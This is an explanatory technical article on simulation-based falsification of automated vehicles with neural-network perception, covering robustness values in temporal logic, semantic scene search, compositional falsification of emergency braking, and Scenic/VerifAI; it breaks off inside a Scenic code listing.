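# Finding the perception errors that cause crashes: system-level falsification in simulation

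## Why the search starts from crashes and not from misread images

System-level falsification tests automated vehicles, aircraft and robots in a simulator. Engineers write down a requirement for the whole machine, for instance that a car never comes within 5 m of an obstacle. A search algorithm then runs one simulated scene after another to find one in which the machine breaks the requirement. Most of these machines use neural networks to interpret camera images or laser scans, and the networks make mistakes. The search is meant to find the mistakes that lead the machine to break the requirement, since many others have no consequences.

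The more familiar way to test a network is to give it a large set of labelled images and count the wrong answers. The count is a useful average, but it weights every error equally, so missing a parked car at 200 m lowers the score as much as missing a pedestrian at 20 m. Falsification starts from a crash, and engineers work back to the images the network misread. The approach grew out of formal methods, the branch of computer science that deals with mathematical specification and proof. Much of the work on machines that use neural networks comes from a group at the University of California, Berkeley.

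### The loop from sensor to vehicle and back

*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) divides such a system into four parts. A sensor, typically a camera, captures an image. The perception component, usually a neural network, turns the image into estimates such as "car ahead at 40 m". The controller turns the estimates into commands to steer, accelerate or brake. The vehicle, which control engineers call the plant, then moves according to its physics.

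The environment of roads, weather and other road users surrounds all four. As the vehicle moves through it, the next image changes. Seshia, Desai and colleagues illustrate this in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* with automatic emergency braking, where a network checks the camera image for obstacles and a controller applies the brakes. A simulation is closed-loop if the system's actions change what its sensors register next. A test on stored images is open-loop because the network's output doesn't affect the next image.

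A misdetection is any wrong output of the perception component: a missed object, a phantom object, a wrong class or a wrong position. In a closed loop, the effect of a misdetection can die out if the perception component finds the object a few frames later and the controller brakes a little harder. The effect can also grow if the late braking leaves the car too close for braking to prevent a crash.

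Driving systems usually consist of modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, according to *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), but some developers train a single network to turn sensor data directly into steering commands. A search for crashes also works on these end-to-end systems. Tracing a crash to a perception error is harder, though, because the system produces no estimate, such as "car ahead at 40 m", to compare with the truth.

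### The same mistake at 60 m and at 30 m

A short calculation shows why the search starts from crashes. A car moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that can brake at 8 m/s² has a stopping distance of 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m. Suppose a stationary obstacle comes into view, the network misses it for exactly one second, and the controller brakes at full force as soon as the network detects it.

If the miss starts 60 m from the obstacle, the car covers 20 m before it brakes. It needs 25 m of the remaining 40 m to brake, so it stops 15 m short of the obstacle. If the miss starts at 30 m, the car has only 10 m left to brake and hits the obstacle at about 15.5 m/s (56 km/h). Without the miss, it would have stopped with 5 m to spare. Two networks can have the same accuracy score even if one makes the first error and the other makes the second.

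By the same arithmetic, an obstacle that appears less than 25 m ahead causes a collision even with perfect perception, so better training of the network would not prevent it. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the stopping distance doubles to 50 m, and the miss at 60 m, which is harmless in the dry, ends in a collision at about 32 km/h. The network makes the same error on both roads. Nobody can tell from images alone which misdetections are dangerous, because that depends on speed, brakes, road and controller.

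Perception accuracy is still related to driving safety. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) reports simulator tests of driving systems in which road users and roadside equipment share sensor data by radio. Perception performance was on average 15.4% lower in scenarios with driving violations than in those without, and violations became more likely as perception errors increased. However, this average does not identify which errors led to the violations. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) summarises earlier research reporting that small perception errors can cause disproportionately large control failures in a closed loop.

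### Why "a pedestrian" has no definition and "do not hit anything" does

We cannot avoid this question by proving that the network is always right, because a proof needs a specification, a precise statement of the correct output for every input, and nobody has one for perception.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), an assessment of the car industry's functional safety standard ISO 26262, considers a function that detects whether a camera image contains a pedestrian. We might first define a pedestrian as an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing upright. Almost anything that fits this description is a pedestrian, but it leaves out a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm, and a person whose head is behind a sign. We might instead rule out anything 8 feet tall or more. Almost nothing that tall is a pedestrian, but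 this rule doesn't exclude dogs, dustbins or postboxes. Most of the difficult cases are objects under 8 feet tall that don't fit the first description.

The first attempt has a deeper problem. An engineer can write it as a logical formula with terms for leg, arm, torso and head, but the input is an array of pixels, and "leg" is no better defined in pixels than "pedestrian" was. Engineers can still write partial specifications, such as requiring that the answer stay the same if the whole scene shifts one pixel to the right. Such a requirement rules out some bad networks but doesn't define a correct answer.

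In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017, first version 2016), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry argue that a formal specification of the learning component is unnecessary in many cases. They propose a system-level specification instead, which is a requirement on the behaviour of the entire system. Their example is a vehicle that must keep a minimum distance from any object while it moves. "This property says nothing about any component that uses machine learning", they write. That is an advantage because a simulator has the position of every object at every moment, so a program can check the distance without looking at any images.

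When engineers trace a crash back to the network, the simulator also lets them check the network's output without a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which nobody can write. The parameters of the simulated scene describe what the image contains, and *CAMUS* (2019) uses them as the basis for formal properties of perception. If the scene has a pedestrian 30 m ahead and the network outputs an empty road, the output is wrong.

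*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) argues for formal requirements on perception, using the example of the fatal crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Different sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the perception system failed to assign her one consistent object class. A requirement that an object keep its class from one moment to the next would have covered that fault, and it can be written without defining a pedestrian. This is a good argument for partial specifications, but it does not weaken the case for system-level ones, because a detector may switch between "bicycle" and "pedestrian" for an object 150 m away on the pavement without affecting the drive.

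The other objection is that "do not hit anything" needs exceptions. Slides from the Toyota Research Institute of North America raise the question of what those exceptions should be. Another driver can ram a car that has done everything right, and a search algorithm that controls the other driver will soon find such crashes. They violate the requirement but contain no information about perception. Practical specifications therefore include conditions. The formula that Seshia, Desai and colleagues give for emergency braking applies only while the automated vehicle is moving, so a pedestrian walking up to a parked car does not count as a failure. Choosing the conditions requires judgement about traffic, which engineers and regulators can discuss without referring to pixels.

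### Looking for one bad run

The search can start once the tester has a specification and a simulator. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines falsification as the search for an x whose simulated run, f(x), violates the specification. Here x is everything the tester may choose, such as a pedestrian's path, the weather or the noise in a sensor. The violating run, with its starting conditions, is a counterexample.

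Formal verification means trying to prove that no such x exists. It needs a mathematical model of every part of the system. For a vehicle with a camera, that includes the network, with its millions or billions of parameters, and the way light from the scene becomes an image. Even for systems without networks, verification has a limit in principle. *STL Falsification*, course slides from the University of Trieste, notes that the general verification problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always return a correct yes or no.

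Falsification requires much less. The runs have a fixed maximum length, the inputs stay within chosen ranges, and the searcher only has to be able to run the simulator, treating the system as a black box. A counterexample proves that the simulated system can fail, but ten thousand runs without one only raise confidence in the system and don't prove that the next run will succeed.

The method also suits only requirements that a finite run can refute. Safety properties, which exclude a bad event such as a collision, are of this kind. The claim that a car will eventually reach its destination, with no time limit, is a liveness property, and no finite run can refute it because the car might still arrive later. If the claim includes a deadline of 100 seconds, a finite run can refute it.

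Random testing also looks for bad runs, but it chooses each scene without using earlier results, which takes very long when failures are rare. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, illustrated the problem for road tests with data from New York taxis. The fleet of 13,437 vehicles drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes with death or serious injury in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate, it takes 122.8 million test miles without such a crash to show with 60% confidence that an automated car is at least as safe. The same calculation gives about 400 million miles for 95% confidence. A simulator runs faster than real time and can start each run in the middle of a difficult situation, but random testing in a simulator still doesn't use earlier runs to decide where to look next.

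### A number for how close a run came

To use what earlier runs have taught, a search needs more from each run than "passed" or "failed". Temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time, supplies this. Two versions are common for vehicles, signal temporal logic (STL) and metric temporal logic (MTL), and both can express a requirement such as

G(dist > 5)

Here "dist" is the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle, and G ("globally") means "at every moment of the run". The other main operators are F, which means "at some moment", and U, which means "until". Each can have a time window.

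A run either satisfies the formula or violates it. It also has a robustness value, which measures how far the run is from violating the formula and is negative if the run violates it. For G(dist > 5), the robustness value is the smallest distance during the run minus 5.

| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run: distance (m) | 30 | 14 | 6 | 9 | |
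| First run: distance minus 5 | 25 | 9 | 1 | 4 | +1 |
| Second run: distance (m) | 30 | 12 | 4 | 7 | |
| Second run: distance minus 5 | 25 | 7 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

In the first run, the car met the requirement with 1 m to spare. In the second, it came 1 m too close. Backing off to 7 m afterwards does not change the result, because G takes the value at the worst moment.

Longer formulas follow similar rules. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. F takes the largest value over time, while G takes the smallest. Fainekos and Pappas developed such a measure for MTL in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. In *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, Donzé, Ferrère and Maler gave an algorithm for STL whose running time grows linearly with the length of the recorded signal, which matters because a search may need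 thousands of runs.

The robustness value turns the search for bugs into a minimisation problem, in which an algorithm looks for the x that makes the robustness value of f(x) smallest and stops when it falls below zero. In the braking example, if the one-second miss starts at distance d, the car covers 20 m before it brakes and 25 m while braking, so it stops d − 45 metres from the obstacle. Under G(dist > 5) the robustness value is then d − 50. For misses that start at 200, 100 and 60 m, the values are +150, +50 and +10. All three tests pass, but the value falls as d falls, so a minimising algorithm tries shorter distances next. At 48 m the value is −2, a counterexample in which the car stops 3 m short of the obstacle.

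If a miss starts below 45 m, the car collides, the distance reaches zero, and the robustness value is −5 regardless of impact speed. A miss that starts at 44 m leads to a collision at 4 m/s, and one that starts at 30 m leads to a collision at 15.5 m/s. Engineers who care about severity also have to measure impact speed.

Real searches are also less orderly than this one. Corso and colleagues note that the robustness value can change abruptly as the inputs change, which hampers algorithms that rely on it changing smoothly, and that variables with large numerical values can dominate it. Rescaling the variables helps, but the engineer must then know their ranges in advance. A search can therefore settle on a scene that is worse than all similar scenes and miss a far worse one that looks different. What it finds also depends on the sampler, the algorithm that picks the next scene.

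### Searching scenes, not pixels

The obvious candidate for x is the image itself, and research on adversarial examples has taken this approach for years. An adversarial example is an input with a small, often imperceptible change that makes a network misclassify it. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) reviews the main techniques. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method, calculates for every pixel whether brightening or darkening it would increase the network's error, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in that direction. This can change the network's answer from, say, "stop sign" to "yield sign".

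Searching for misread images has several defects as a way of finding crashes. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million colour values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has more than four million digits. Nearly all of them are noise that no camera on a road will ever record. In the lecture slides *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, Seshia (2021) also asks about large pixel changes that barely affect an image's meaning. When a cloud covers the sun, almost every pixel changes but the traffic situation does not, so a method that allows only tiny pixel changes will never try this case.

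The alternative is to search a semantic feature space, a small set of meaningful scene parameters such as the positions and colours of the cars, the weather and the time of day. The simulator's graphics engine renders each choice of parameters as an image for the network. In their emergency braking study, Dreossi and colleagues varied how far ahead the other car was, how far to the side it was, and how bright the image was. A hundred steps for each gives a million scenes, all of which a person can understand and describe. Engineers can also define much richer spaces in a dedicated language such as Scenic and search them with a toolkit such as VerifAI.

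*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh et al., 2019) describes the ordinary adversarial example by three conditions: the altered input belongs to an allowed set, it lies within a given distance of the original, and it changes the network's behaviour in the way the attacker wants. In the semantic version, the search runs over scenes and the third condition applies to the vehicle instead of the network, so an input is adversarial only if it leads the whole system to violate its specification.

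Dreossi, Jha and Seshia argue for this shift on the grounds that not every adversarial example for a network leads to harm. Their braking study includes two images that Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier, misclassified. In the first, the other car was too far away to be a hazard. In the second, it was driving slightly on the wrong side of the road and was close enough that the error could bring the cars closer than the safe distance. To find images of the second kind without simulating everything, they first identified the situations where a network error could matter, a set they call the region of uncertainty.

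They still consider pixel-level attacks worth studying for security. Someone who can tamper with the camera feed can make changes that weather and traffic do not produce, and a search over positions and brightness will not find them. The search will also miss ordinary hazards outside its parameters. If fog is not a parameter, no simulated run includes it, and a vehicle that fails only in fog will pass.

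## Emergency braking: dividing the search between the vehicle and its image classifier

The region of uncertainty comes from a study of automatic emergency braking. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) asked which mistakes of an image classifier make a braking car crash. A cyber-physical system, such as a car with automatic brakes, is a machine whose software controls physical parts. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had yet falsified a temporal logic specification for a closed-loop cyber-physical system containing a neural network. The 2019 journal version added a second study, in which a car brakes for cows.

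They call the method compositional because it splits the search in two. One program searches over speeds and distances without using any pictures, and another searches over pictures without simulating the vehicle. Suppose there are 1,000 combinations of speed and distance, and 1,000 pictures. Trying every picture with every combination would take a million simulations. The divided search simulates each combination twice, once with each of two simple stand-ins for the network, and runs the network once on each picture. The total is 2,000 simulations and 1,000 classifications, plus a few runs of the complete system at the end.

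### Two sets of simulations and a subtraction

The search proceeds in five steps.

1. The program replaces the network with a perfect classifier and simulates the vehicle from many starting conditions. The starting conditions from which the vehicle meets its specification form a set, U⁺. Dreossi and colleagues call this the optimistic abstraction, an abstraction being a simplified stand-in for a component.
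2. It repeats the simulations with a classifier that is wrong about every picture, the pessimistic abstraction. The safe starting conditions now form the set U⁻.
3. It subtracts U⁻ from U⁺. What remains is the region of uncertainty: the starting conditions that are safe with perfect perception and unsafe with perception that is always wrong.
4. A second program, the machine learning analyzer, translates the region into pictures, runs the real network on a sample of them and notes which ones it misreads.
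5. The first program simulates the complete system with the misread pictures. If the vehicle violates its specification, the search has found a counterexample. If not, the program updates the region and goes back to step 4, until it finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

A simplified car illustrates the subtraction. It uses a camera for obstacles beyond 30 m and a radar for nearer ones, and brakes fully, at 8 m/s², as soon as either detects one. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), it needs 39 m to stop. If it starts 60 m from a stationary obstacle and its classifier is perfect, it stops 21 m short. If the classifier is always wrong, the car starts braking only when the radar detects the obstacle at 30 m, and hits it at 12 m/s. This starting condition therefore belongs to the region.

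At 20 m/s the same car needs 25 m to stop, and the radar alone prevents the crash. At 25 m/s from a distance of 35 m, it crashes even with a perfect classifier. Neither condition belongs to the region, because the classifier doesn't affect whether the car crashes. The region covers about 8% of the starting conditions with speeds up to 30 m/s and distances up to 60 m, so the search for misclassified images can skip the other 92%.

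For the simulations, Dreossi and colleagues used Breach, a falsifier for signal temporal logic that their group at Berkeley had developed, but the method also works with other falsifiers, which have improved a good deal. The tool in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which lets a language model choose the inputs, ranked first on 14 of 21 specifications from the ARCH-COMP benchmarks. On six of the specifications, its first simulation was a counterexample in every trial. A purely numerical search can hardly do that, because it has no information to guide its first choice of inputs. A better falsifier speeds up the vehicle's half of the search but not the image classifier's half.

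### From a starting distance to a picture

The analyzer needs a way to relate the vehicle's situation to what the camera would record. Dreossi and colleagues made their pictures by placing a car on a photograph of a desert road. Three parameters, each ranging from 0 to 1, set the car's lateral position, its distance and the picture's brightness. The point (0, 0, 0) is a dark picture with a car close by on the left, and (1, 1, 1) is a bright one with a car far away on the right. Every picture contains a car, so "no car" is always wrong.

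The researchers manually mapped distance in the simulation to distance in the picture. A starting distance of 40 m corresponds to 0.2, 45 m to 0.225 and 56 m to 0.28, so the picture's full distance axis, from 0 to 1, represents 200 m. Lateral position and brightness have no counterpart in the vehicle simulation, and the analyzer can choose them freely.

The search must still choose which points to try. Low-discrepancy sequences fill the space more evenly than random points, which tend to clump and leave gaps. Discrepancy measures the difference between the share of points in a box and the box's share of the volume. A box with a tenth of the volume should hold about a tenth of the points.

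The Halton sequence is easy to compute by hand. To get the fourth value in base 2, write 4 as 100, reverse the digits to 001 and put them after the point. In base 2, 0.001 is 1/8. For several dimensions, each axis gets its own prime number as a base. With bases 2, 3 and 5 for the three axes, the first six pictures are these:

| Point | Lateral position (base 2) | Distance (base 3) | Distance in metres | Brightness (base 5) |
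|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 67 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.667 | 133 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.111 | 22 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.444 | 89 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.778 | 156 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.375 | 0.222 | 44 | 0.24 |

Each new value lands in a gap that the earlier ones left. A lattice sequence also gives even coverage. For m points, the first coordinate of point i is i/m, and each other coordinate is the fractional part of i times a fixed irrational number.

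*Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2017) recommends both sequences because they reveal clusters of misread pictures as well as isolated errors that uniform random sampling would easily miss. There is also some evidence from driving tests. In a pedestrian-crossing experiment with *Paracosm* (2019), a language and tool for programming such tests, Halton points covered the parameters more evenly than random points and revealed more failures, especially when there were few tests.

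### A map of the classifier's mistakes

Dreossi and colleagues examined two general-purpose image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They ran each network on 1,000 lattice points and recorded whether it detected the car. They then interpolated linearly between the points to build a map that predicts the network's output for every other combination of position, distance and brightness. The algorithm tests the map on new pictures and adds sample points until the map's error rate falls below a chosen threshold.

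On 300 randomly chosen pictures, the map for AlexNet disagreed with the network 26 times, an error rate of 0.0867, and the map for Inception-v3 disagreed 52 times, a rate of 0.1733. These rates measure how closely each map matched its network, not how often the network was wrong about the car. Inception-v3 recognised the car in more of the pictures than AlexNet did, although its map was less accurate.

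AlexNet usually found the car when it was in one of the two lanes and often missed it in the middle of the road. The researchers suggest that its training set may have had too few pictures of cars in the middle. They also found that Inception-v3 made an error at the point (0.1933, 0.0244, 0.4589) but was correct at the points around it.

The map is coarse, however. A thousand points in a unit cube are about 0.1 apart along each axis, which is 20 m on the distance axis. Only about 150 of them show a car between 30 and 60 m away, the range that mattered in the braking study. A small pocket of errors can fit between the points, so the map helps to find misread pictures but cannot show that there are no others.

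### Speeds up to 40 mph, distances up to 60 m

The first vehicle was a model in Simulink, a program for simulating control systems. It had a four-speed automatic transmission and a braking controller with four modes. In safe mode, the controller does nothing. In warning mode, the driver should brake, and if the driver doesn't, the controller switches to braking mode and slows the car. If the controller calculates that a crash is unavoidable, it enters the fourth mode and brakes fully to limit the damage.

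The radars measure the distance to obstacles up to 30 m away. Beyond that, the controller relies on the camera and classifier, and it enters warning mode when they report an obstacle. Dreossi and colleagues varied the car's starting speed from 0 to 40 mph and its starting distance from a stationary car ahead from 0 to 60 m. The specification, G(¬(dist ≤ 0)), required that the cars never collide.

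After computing the region of uncertainty, they picked starting conditions from it, including 25 mph at 40 m. The distance fixed the second coordinate of the picture at 0.2. They chose the other two from the map for AlexNet, which predicted errors at brightness 0.2 for lateral positions between 0.4 and 0.5. They then ran the complete system with the picture (0.5, 0.2, 0.2). The robustness value was −24.60, so the run was a counterexample. The table lists the other runs they report.

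| Starting speed | Starting distance | Car ahead in the picture | AlexNet's answer | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | middle | wrong | −24.60 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | middle | wrong | −23.86 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | far right | right | +9.09 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | middle | wrong | −24.38 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | far left | right | +12.41 |
| 24 mph | 35 m | not given | wrong | +7.40 |
| 25 mph | 45 m | not given | wrong | +7.67 |
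| 28 mph | 50 m | not given | wrong | +9.93 |

For this specification, the robustness value is the smallest distance between the car and the obstacle during the run. A value of +9.93 means the car stopped about 10 m short of the obstacle. A negative value such as −24.60 is possible because the model evidently lets the car drive through the obstacle, whereas a real car would stop against it.

The runs with the car moved sideways are the best evidence that the classifier's mistake causes the collision. Two runs at 27 mph and 45 m differed only in the car's lateral position in the picture. The vehicle simulation does not model lateral position, so the car was an obstacle straight ahead in both. When the car was at the edge of the road, AlexNet recognised it and there was no collision.

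At 45 m, the same kind of error is harmless at 25 mph but leads to a collision at 27 mph. The robustness value drops abruptly between these speeds, from +7.67 to −23.86, so a search that follows falling values has little to indicate that a crash is close.

The collisions also depend on the simulated controller. A car at 25 mph that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 8 m, and the radar detects the obstacle at 30 m, so a car that braked promptly and hard would easily avoid a collision despite AlexNet's error. The modelled car crashed, so its controller or brakes must respond far less effectively.

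Inception-v3's isolated error had no effect. The error's distance coordinate of 0.0244 corresponds to 4.88 m, where the controller uses the radar and ignores the classifier. From that distance, the car collides at every starting speed from 4 to 40 mph, whether or not the network recognises the obstacle.

### One picture for the whole approach

Each run in the Simulink study took as input a starting speed, a starting distance and one synthetic picture, for example (0.5, 0.2, 0.2). A real camera would deliver a stream of pictures, with the obstacle slightly larger in each. The simulation is therefore closed-loop for the radar, whose readings change as the vehicle moves, but open-loop for the camera.

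The car takes about 0.9 seconds to come within radar range from 40 m at 25 mph, and about 1.9 seconds from 56 m at 31 mph. A camera recording 30 pictures a second would take 27 pictures in the first case and 56 in the second, and the study assumes that AlexNet would misread all of them. This is plausible, since AlexNet missed the car at 40, 45 and 56 m with the same lateral position and brightness. But three pictures aren't enough to establish that it would miss the car at every distance in between, and a single correct answer at 35 m might have put the controller into warning mode in time.

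Because each run uses a single picture and the classifier reports only whether it contains a car, the classifier is either right or wrong for the whole run. If it is wrong, the run is identical to the pessimistic simulation from the same start. Inside the region of uncertainty, such a run ends in a collision by definition, so no error there should be benign.

Three candidates from the region turned out to be harmless, probably because Breach finds the region's border only approximately, by sampling. All six runs with wrong answers fit a single border, a threshold speed that rises with distance. The threshold is between 25 and 27 mph at 45 m, above 28 mph at 50 m and below 31 mph at 56 m. The harmless starts are on the safe side of it. The last step of the algorithm corrected the border, which is worth doing, but in this study it could not reveal anything new about how the vehicle responds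 to the classifier.

### Braking for cows

The second study used a moving camera. Dreossi and colleagues modified a driving simulator that Udacity had built with the Unity game engine so that the car follows fixed waypoints while a braking system controls its speed. The camera sends pictures to a small network that classifies them as "cow" or "not cow". When the output is "cow", the car brakes to a stop.

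The researchers trained the network on 800 road pictures and validated it on another 200, where it reached 95% accuracy. They then used both Halton points and a regular grid to vary the cow's rotation, its lateral position (by up to 4 m in either direction), and the strength of the red colour channel. The network's errors clustered in one corner of this space, with an isolated error elsewhere. The car hit the cow in most of the simulations with the misclassified configurations.

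This study ran the full system without using the perfect and always-wrong classifiers. It shows that synthetic scenes can produce a sequence of images that leads to a crash, but it does not test the region of uncertainty.

In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi and colleagues tried to repair the network by adding the images it had misclassified to its training set. The retrained networks reached about 92% accuracy on the validation set, but the car still hit the cow in the difficult configurations. It did so at a lower speed, apparently because the network recognised the cow earlier. The specification only distinguishes collision from no collision, so by that standard the retraining brought no improvement in these configurations.

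They also tried a training method that penalises only confident mistakes. One version learned to classify 89% of the counterexamples correctly, but its accuracy on the ordinary test pictures fell to 50%, no better than chance.

### When some detections are worse than none

The subtraction assumes that a start is safe with any classifier if it is safe with one that is always wrong. Neither study tested this. The Simulink study could not, because its classifier was always right or always wrong within a run, and the cow study did not use the region. Dreossi and colleagues describe the region as containing all environment behaviours that could lead to a failure when the network malfunctions, but they offer no proof. They describe even the simpler claim that U⁺ contains U⁻ only as "expected".

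The assumption is true if every additional detection can only lower the car's speed from then on. The cow-braking car meets this condition because a single detection makes it brake to a standstill. The worst possible network for this car is one that never reports the cow.

A system with a tracker, which keeps a record of objects from one image to the next, may also satisfy it. In the system that *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) examines, the tracker loses an object after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses, making fourteen in a row, lead to a crash with a stopped car. If the detector recognises the car now and then, the count restarts and the tracker keeps the object.

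Memory can also have the opposite effect. Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 12 m/s (about 27 mph) from 60 m away. It can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 9 m to stop. To avoid braking for false alarms, its controller waits to brake until it has tracked an object under the same label for one second. Beyond 30 m, only the camera can detect the vehicle, with the label "car". Within 30 m, the radar always detects it, and the label is "car" if the camera recognises it and "unknown object" if not. Whenever the label changes or the object disappears, the controller starts a new track and restarts the one-second wait.

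| What the camera does | When the controller starts braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Always recognises the vehicle | at 48 m | stops 39 m short |
| Never recognises it | at 18 m | stops 9 m short |
| Recognises it for half a second, misses it for half a second, and so on | never | hits it at 12 m/s (43 km/h) |

With no detections, the label stays "unknown object" from 30 m onwards, so the car brakes after one second and avoids a crash. With the flickering camera, no label lasts longer than half a second, so the controller never brakes and the car crashes, even though the classifier is right half the time.

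The method would never find this crash. The start (12 m/s, 60 m) is safe with the perfect classifier, so it belongs to U⁺. It is also safe with the always-wrong classifier, so it belongs to U⁻, and the subtraction removes it. The analyzer therefore never looks for misread pictures at this speed and distance. Over a five-second approach at ten pictures a second, the classifier can produce 2⁵⁰ patterns of hits and misses, about a quadrillion, and the method has checked only two. Anyone who derives a requirement on the network from the region will also leave the other patterns unchecked.

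The controller in the example is badly designed, but cars with a similar flaw have driven on public roads. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one in its report on the fatal Uber crash in Tempe. The test vehicle was travelling at 44 mph when it first detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before impact. The system switched its label for her among "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it discarded the history of her movement. Several times it predicted that she would stay where she was.

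The system detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then it suppressed braking for one second, a delay that Uber had introduced because of concerns about false alarms. The crash shows that a real system discarded an object's history whenever its label changed. Uber later altered the software to keep that history. A constant wrong label might not have saved her, however, because while she was labelled "vehicle" or "bicycle", the system predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane.

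Simulations with artificial errors also suggest that the timing of errors matters. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, the controller treated a car that reappeared after a dropout as a new object and braked late. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the share of successful detections did.

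Even a controller without such timers can violate common-sense assumptions about what is safer. In *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021) found emergency-braking cases in which starting farther from the obstacle was more dangerous, and others in which starting at a lower speed was more dangerous.

In the speed example, the car brakes at 10 m/s² within 11 m of the obstacle and at 3 m/s² farther away. Once a second, it has a 50% chance of detecting the obstacle. Starting from 20 m at 9 m/s, the car is 11 m away after one second, just close enough for strong braking, and has a 50% chance of avoiding the collision. At 8 m/s, it is still 12 m away after one second, so a detection then produces only weak braking, and the chance of avoiding the collision falls to 34%.

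Such cases seem to be uncommon. In a small model of the braking system, Cleaveland and colleagues compared 17 pairs of states, and in 15 of them the supposedly safer state was always at least as safe. The exceptions were probably close to thresholds where the controller changes its braking. These comparisons concern distance and speed, so 15 out of 17 does not measure the reliability of the region of uncertainty. But the Simulink controller also changes mode at fixed thresholds, so those are places to look for trouble.

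Classifiers that do more than answer yes or no add a further difficulty. When the correct answer is "car" and the only alternative is "no car", there is one way to be wrong, but a network that estimates distance can be wrong by 2 m or by 50 m, in either direction. A large overestimate delays the braking, while an underestimate may cause a sudden stop that endangers the traffic behind. The pessimistic simulation therefore has to use a specific error, and the worst one may change from moment to moment.

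One remedy is to let the falsifier choose the classifier's answer separately at each moment of the pessimistic simulation. A start would count as safe only if no pattern of answers leads to a crash. In the example, the start at 12 m/s and 60 m would be added to the region. However, the search would be much larger, and the region may include many patterns that no real network produces.

More recent work gives each error a probability instead. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate probabilistic model of the network for each environment condition and combines it with models of the controller and the vehicle, so the calculation includes runs in which the network is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) has a stricter aim, which is that the lowest probability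 of safety computed from the model should never exceed the real system's probability of safety. The always-wrong classifier was meant to be cautious in this way, but in the flickering example, the analysis that uses it finds the car safe when the real car crashes.

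## Traffic cones missed by a detector: describing scenarios in Scenic and searching them with VerifAI

The Simulink braking study gave its classifier one picture per run. In *VERIFAI*, another Berkeley study, Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) simulated an automated car whose network processed camera images throughout the drive. The car had to steer around a disabled car and some traffic cones blocking the road.

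A line detector that uses no machine learning keeps the automated car in its lane. A neural network based on the object detector squeezeDet estimates the distance to the cones, and when the estimate drops below 15 m, the controller starts a lane change. The specification written in metric temporal logic requires the car to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not to overshoot while changing lanes.

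The search could vary the positions and orientations of all objects, the colour of the disabled car, and the automated car's cruising speed and reaction time. It found a scene in which the disabled car was orange and the network failed to detect the cones in front of that car. The lane change started too late, and the automated car crashed into the disabled one. At 10 m/s, a car covers 15 m in 1.5 seconds, so a detection half a second late uses up a third of the room for the manoeuvre.

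The failure is easy to understand in hindsight, since traffic cones are usually orange too, but a tester who had left the disabled car white would never have found it. Testers only had to include the car's colour among the parameters, without suspecting beforehand that it mattered. The published evidence is a single scene. Dreossi and colleagues write that the search found failures efficiently, but they don't report how many simulations it took or how often an orange car led to a crash.

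### The scene as a short program

*Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019) introduced a programming language for describing sensible scenes, because if cars were scattered over a map at random, many would face sideways and some would overlap. A Scenic program contains random choices, so each run produces a different scene, and the program defines a probability distribution over scenes. The first version described only still scenes. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) added moving road users and a connection to VerifAI, the toolkit that searches the scenes.

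The program below, written in Scenic 3 syntax, describes a situation like the one with the orange car. "TestedCar" stands for the network and controller under test, and the line that loads a map is omitted.

```
 1  model scenic.simulators.carla.model
 2  behavior SetOff(trigger):
 3      while (distance from self to ego) > trigger:
 4          wait
 5      do FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=5)
 6  ego = new Car with behavior TestedCar(VerifaiRange(6, 12))
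 7  cone = new Cone ahead of ego by Range(30, 50)
 8  gap = Range(2, 6)
 9  wreck = new Car ahead of cone by gap,
10      facing Range(-20, 20) deg relative to roadDirection,
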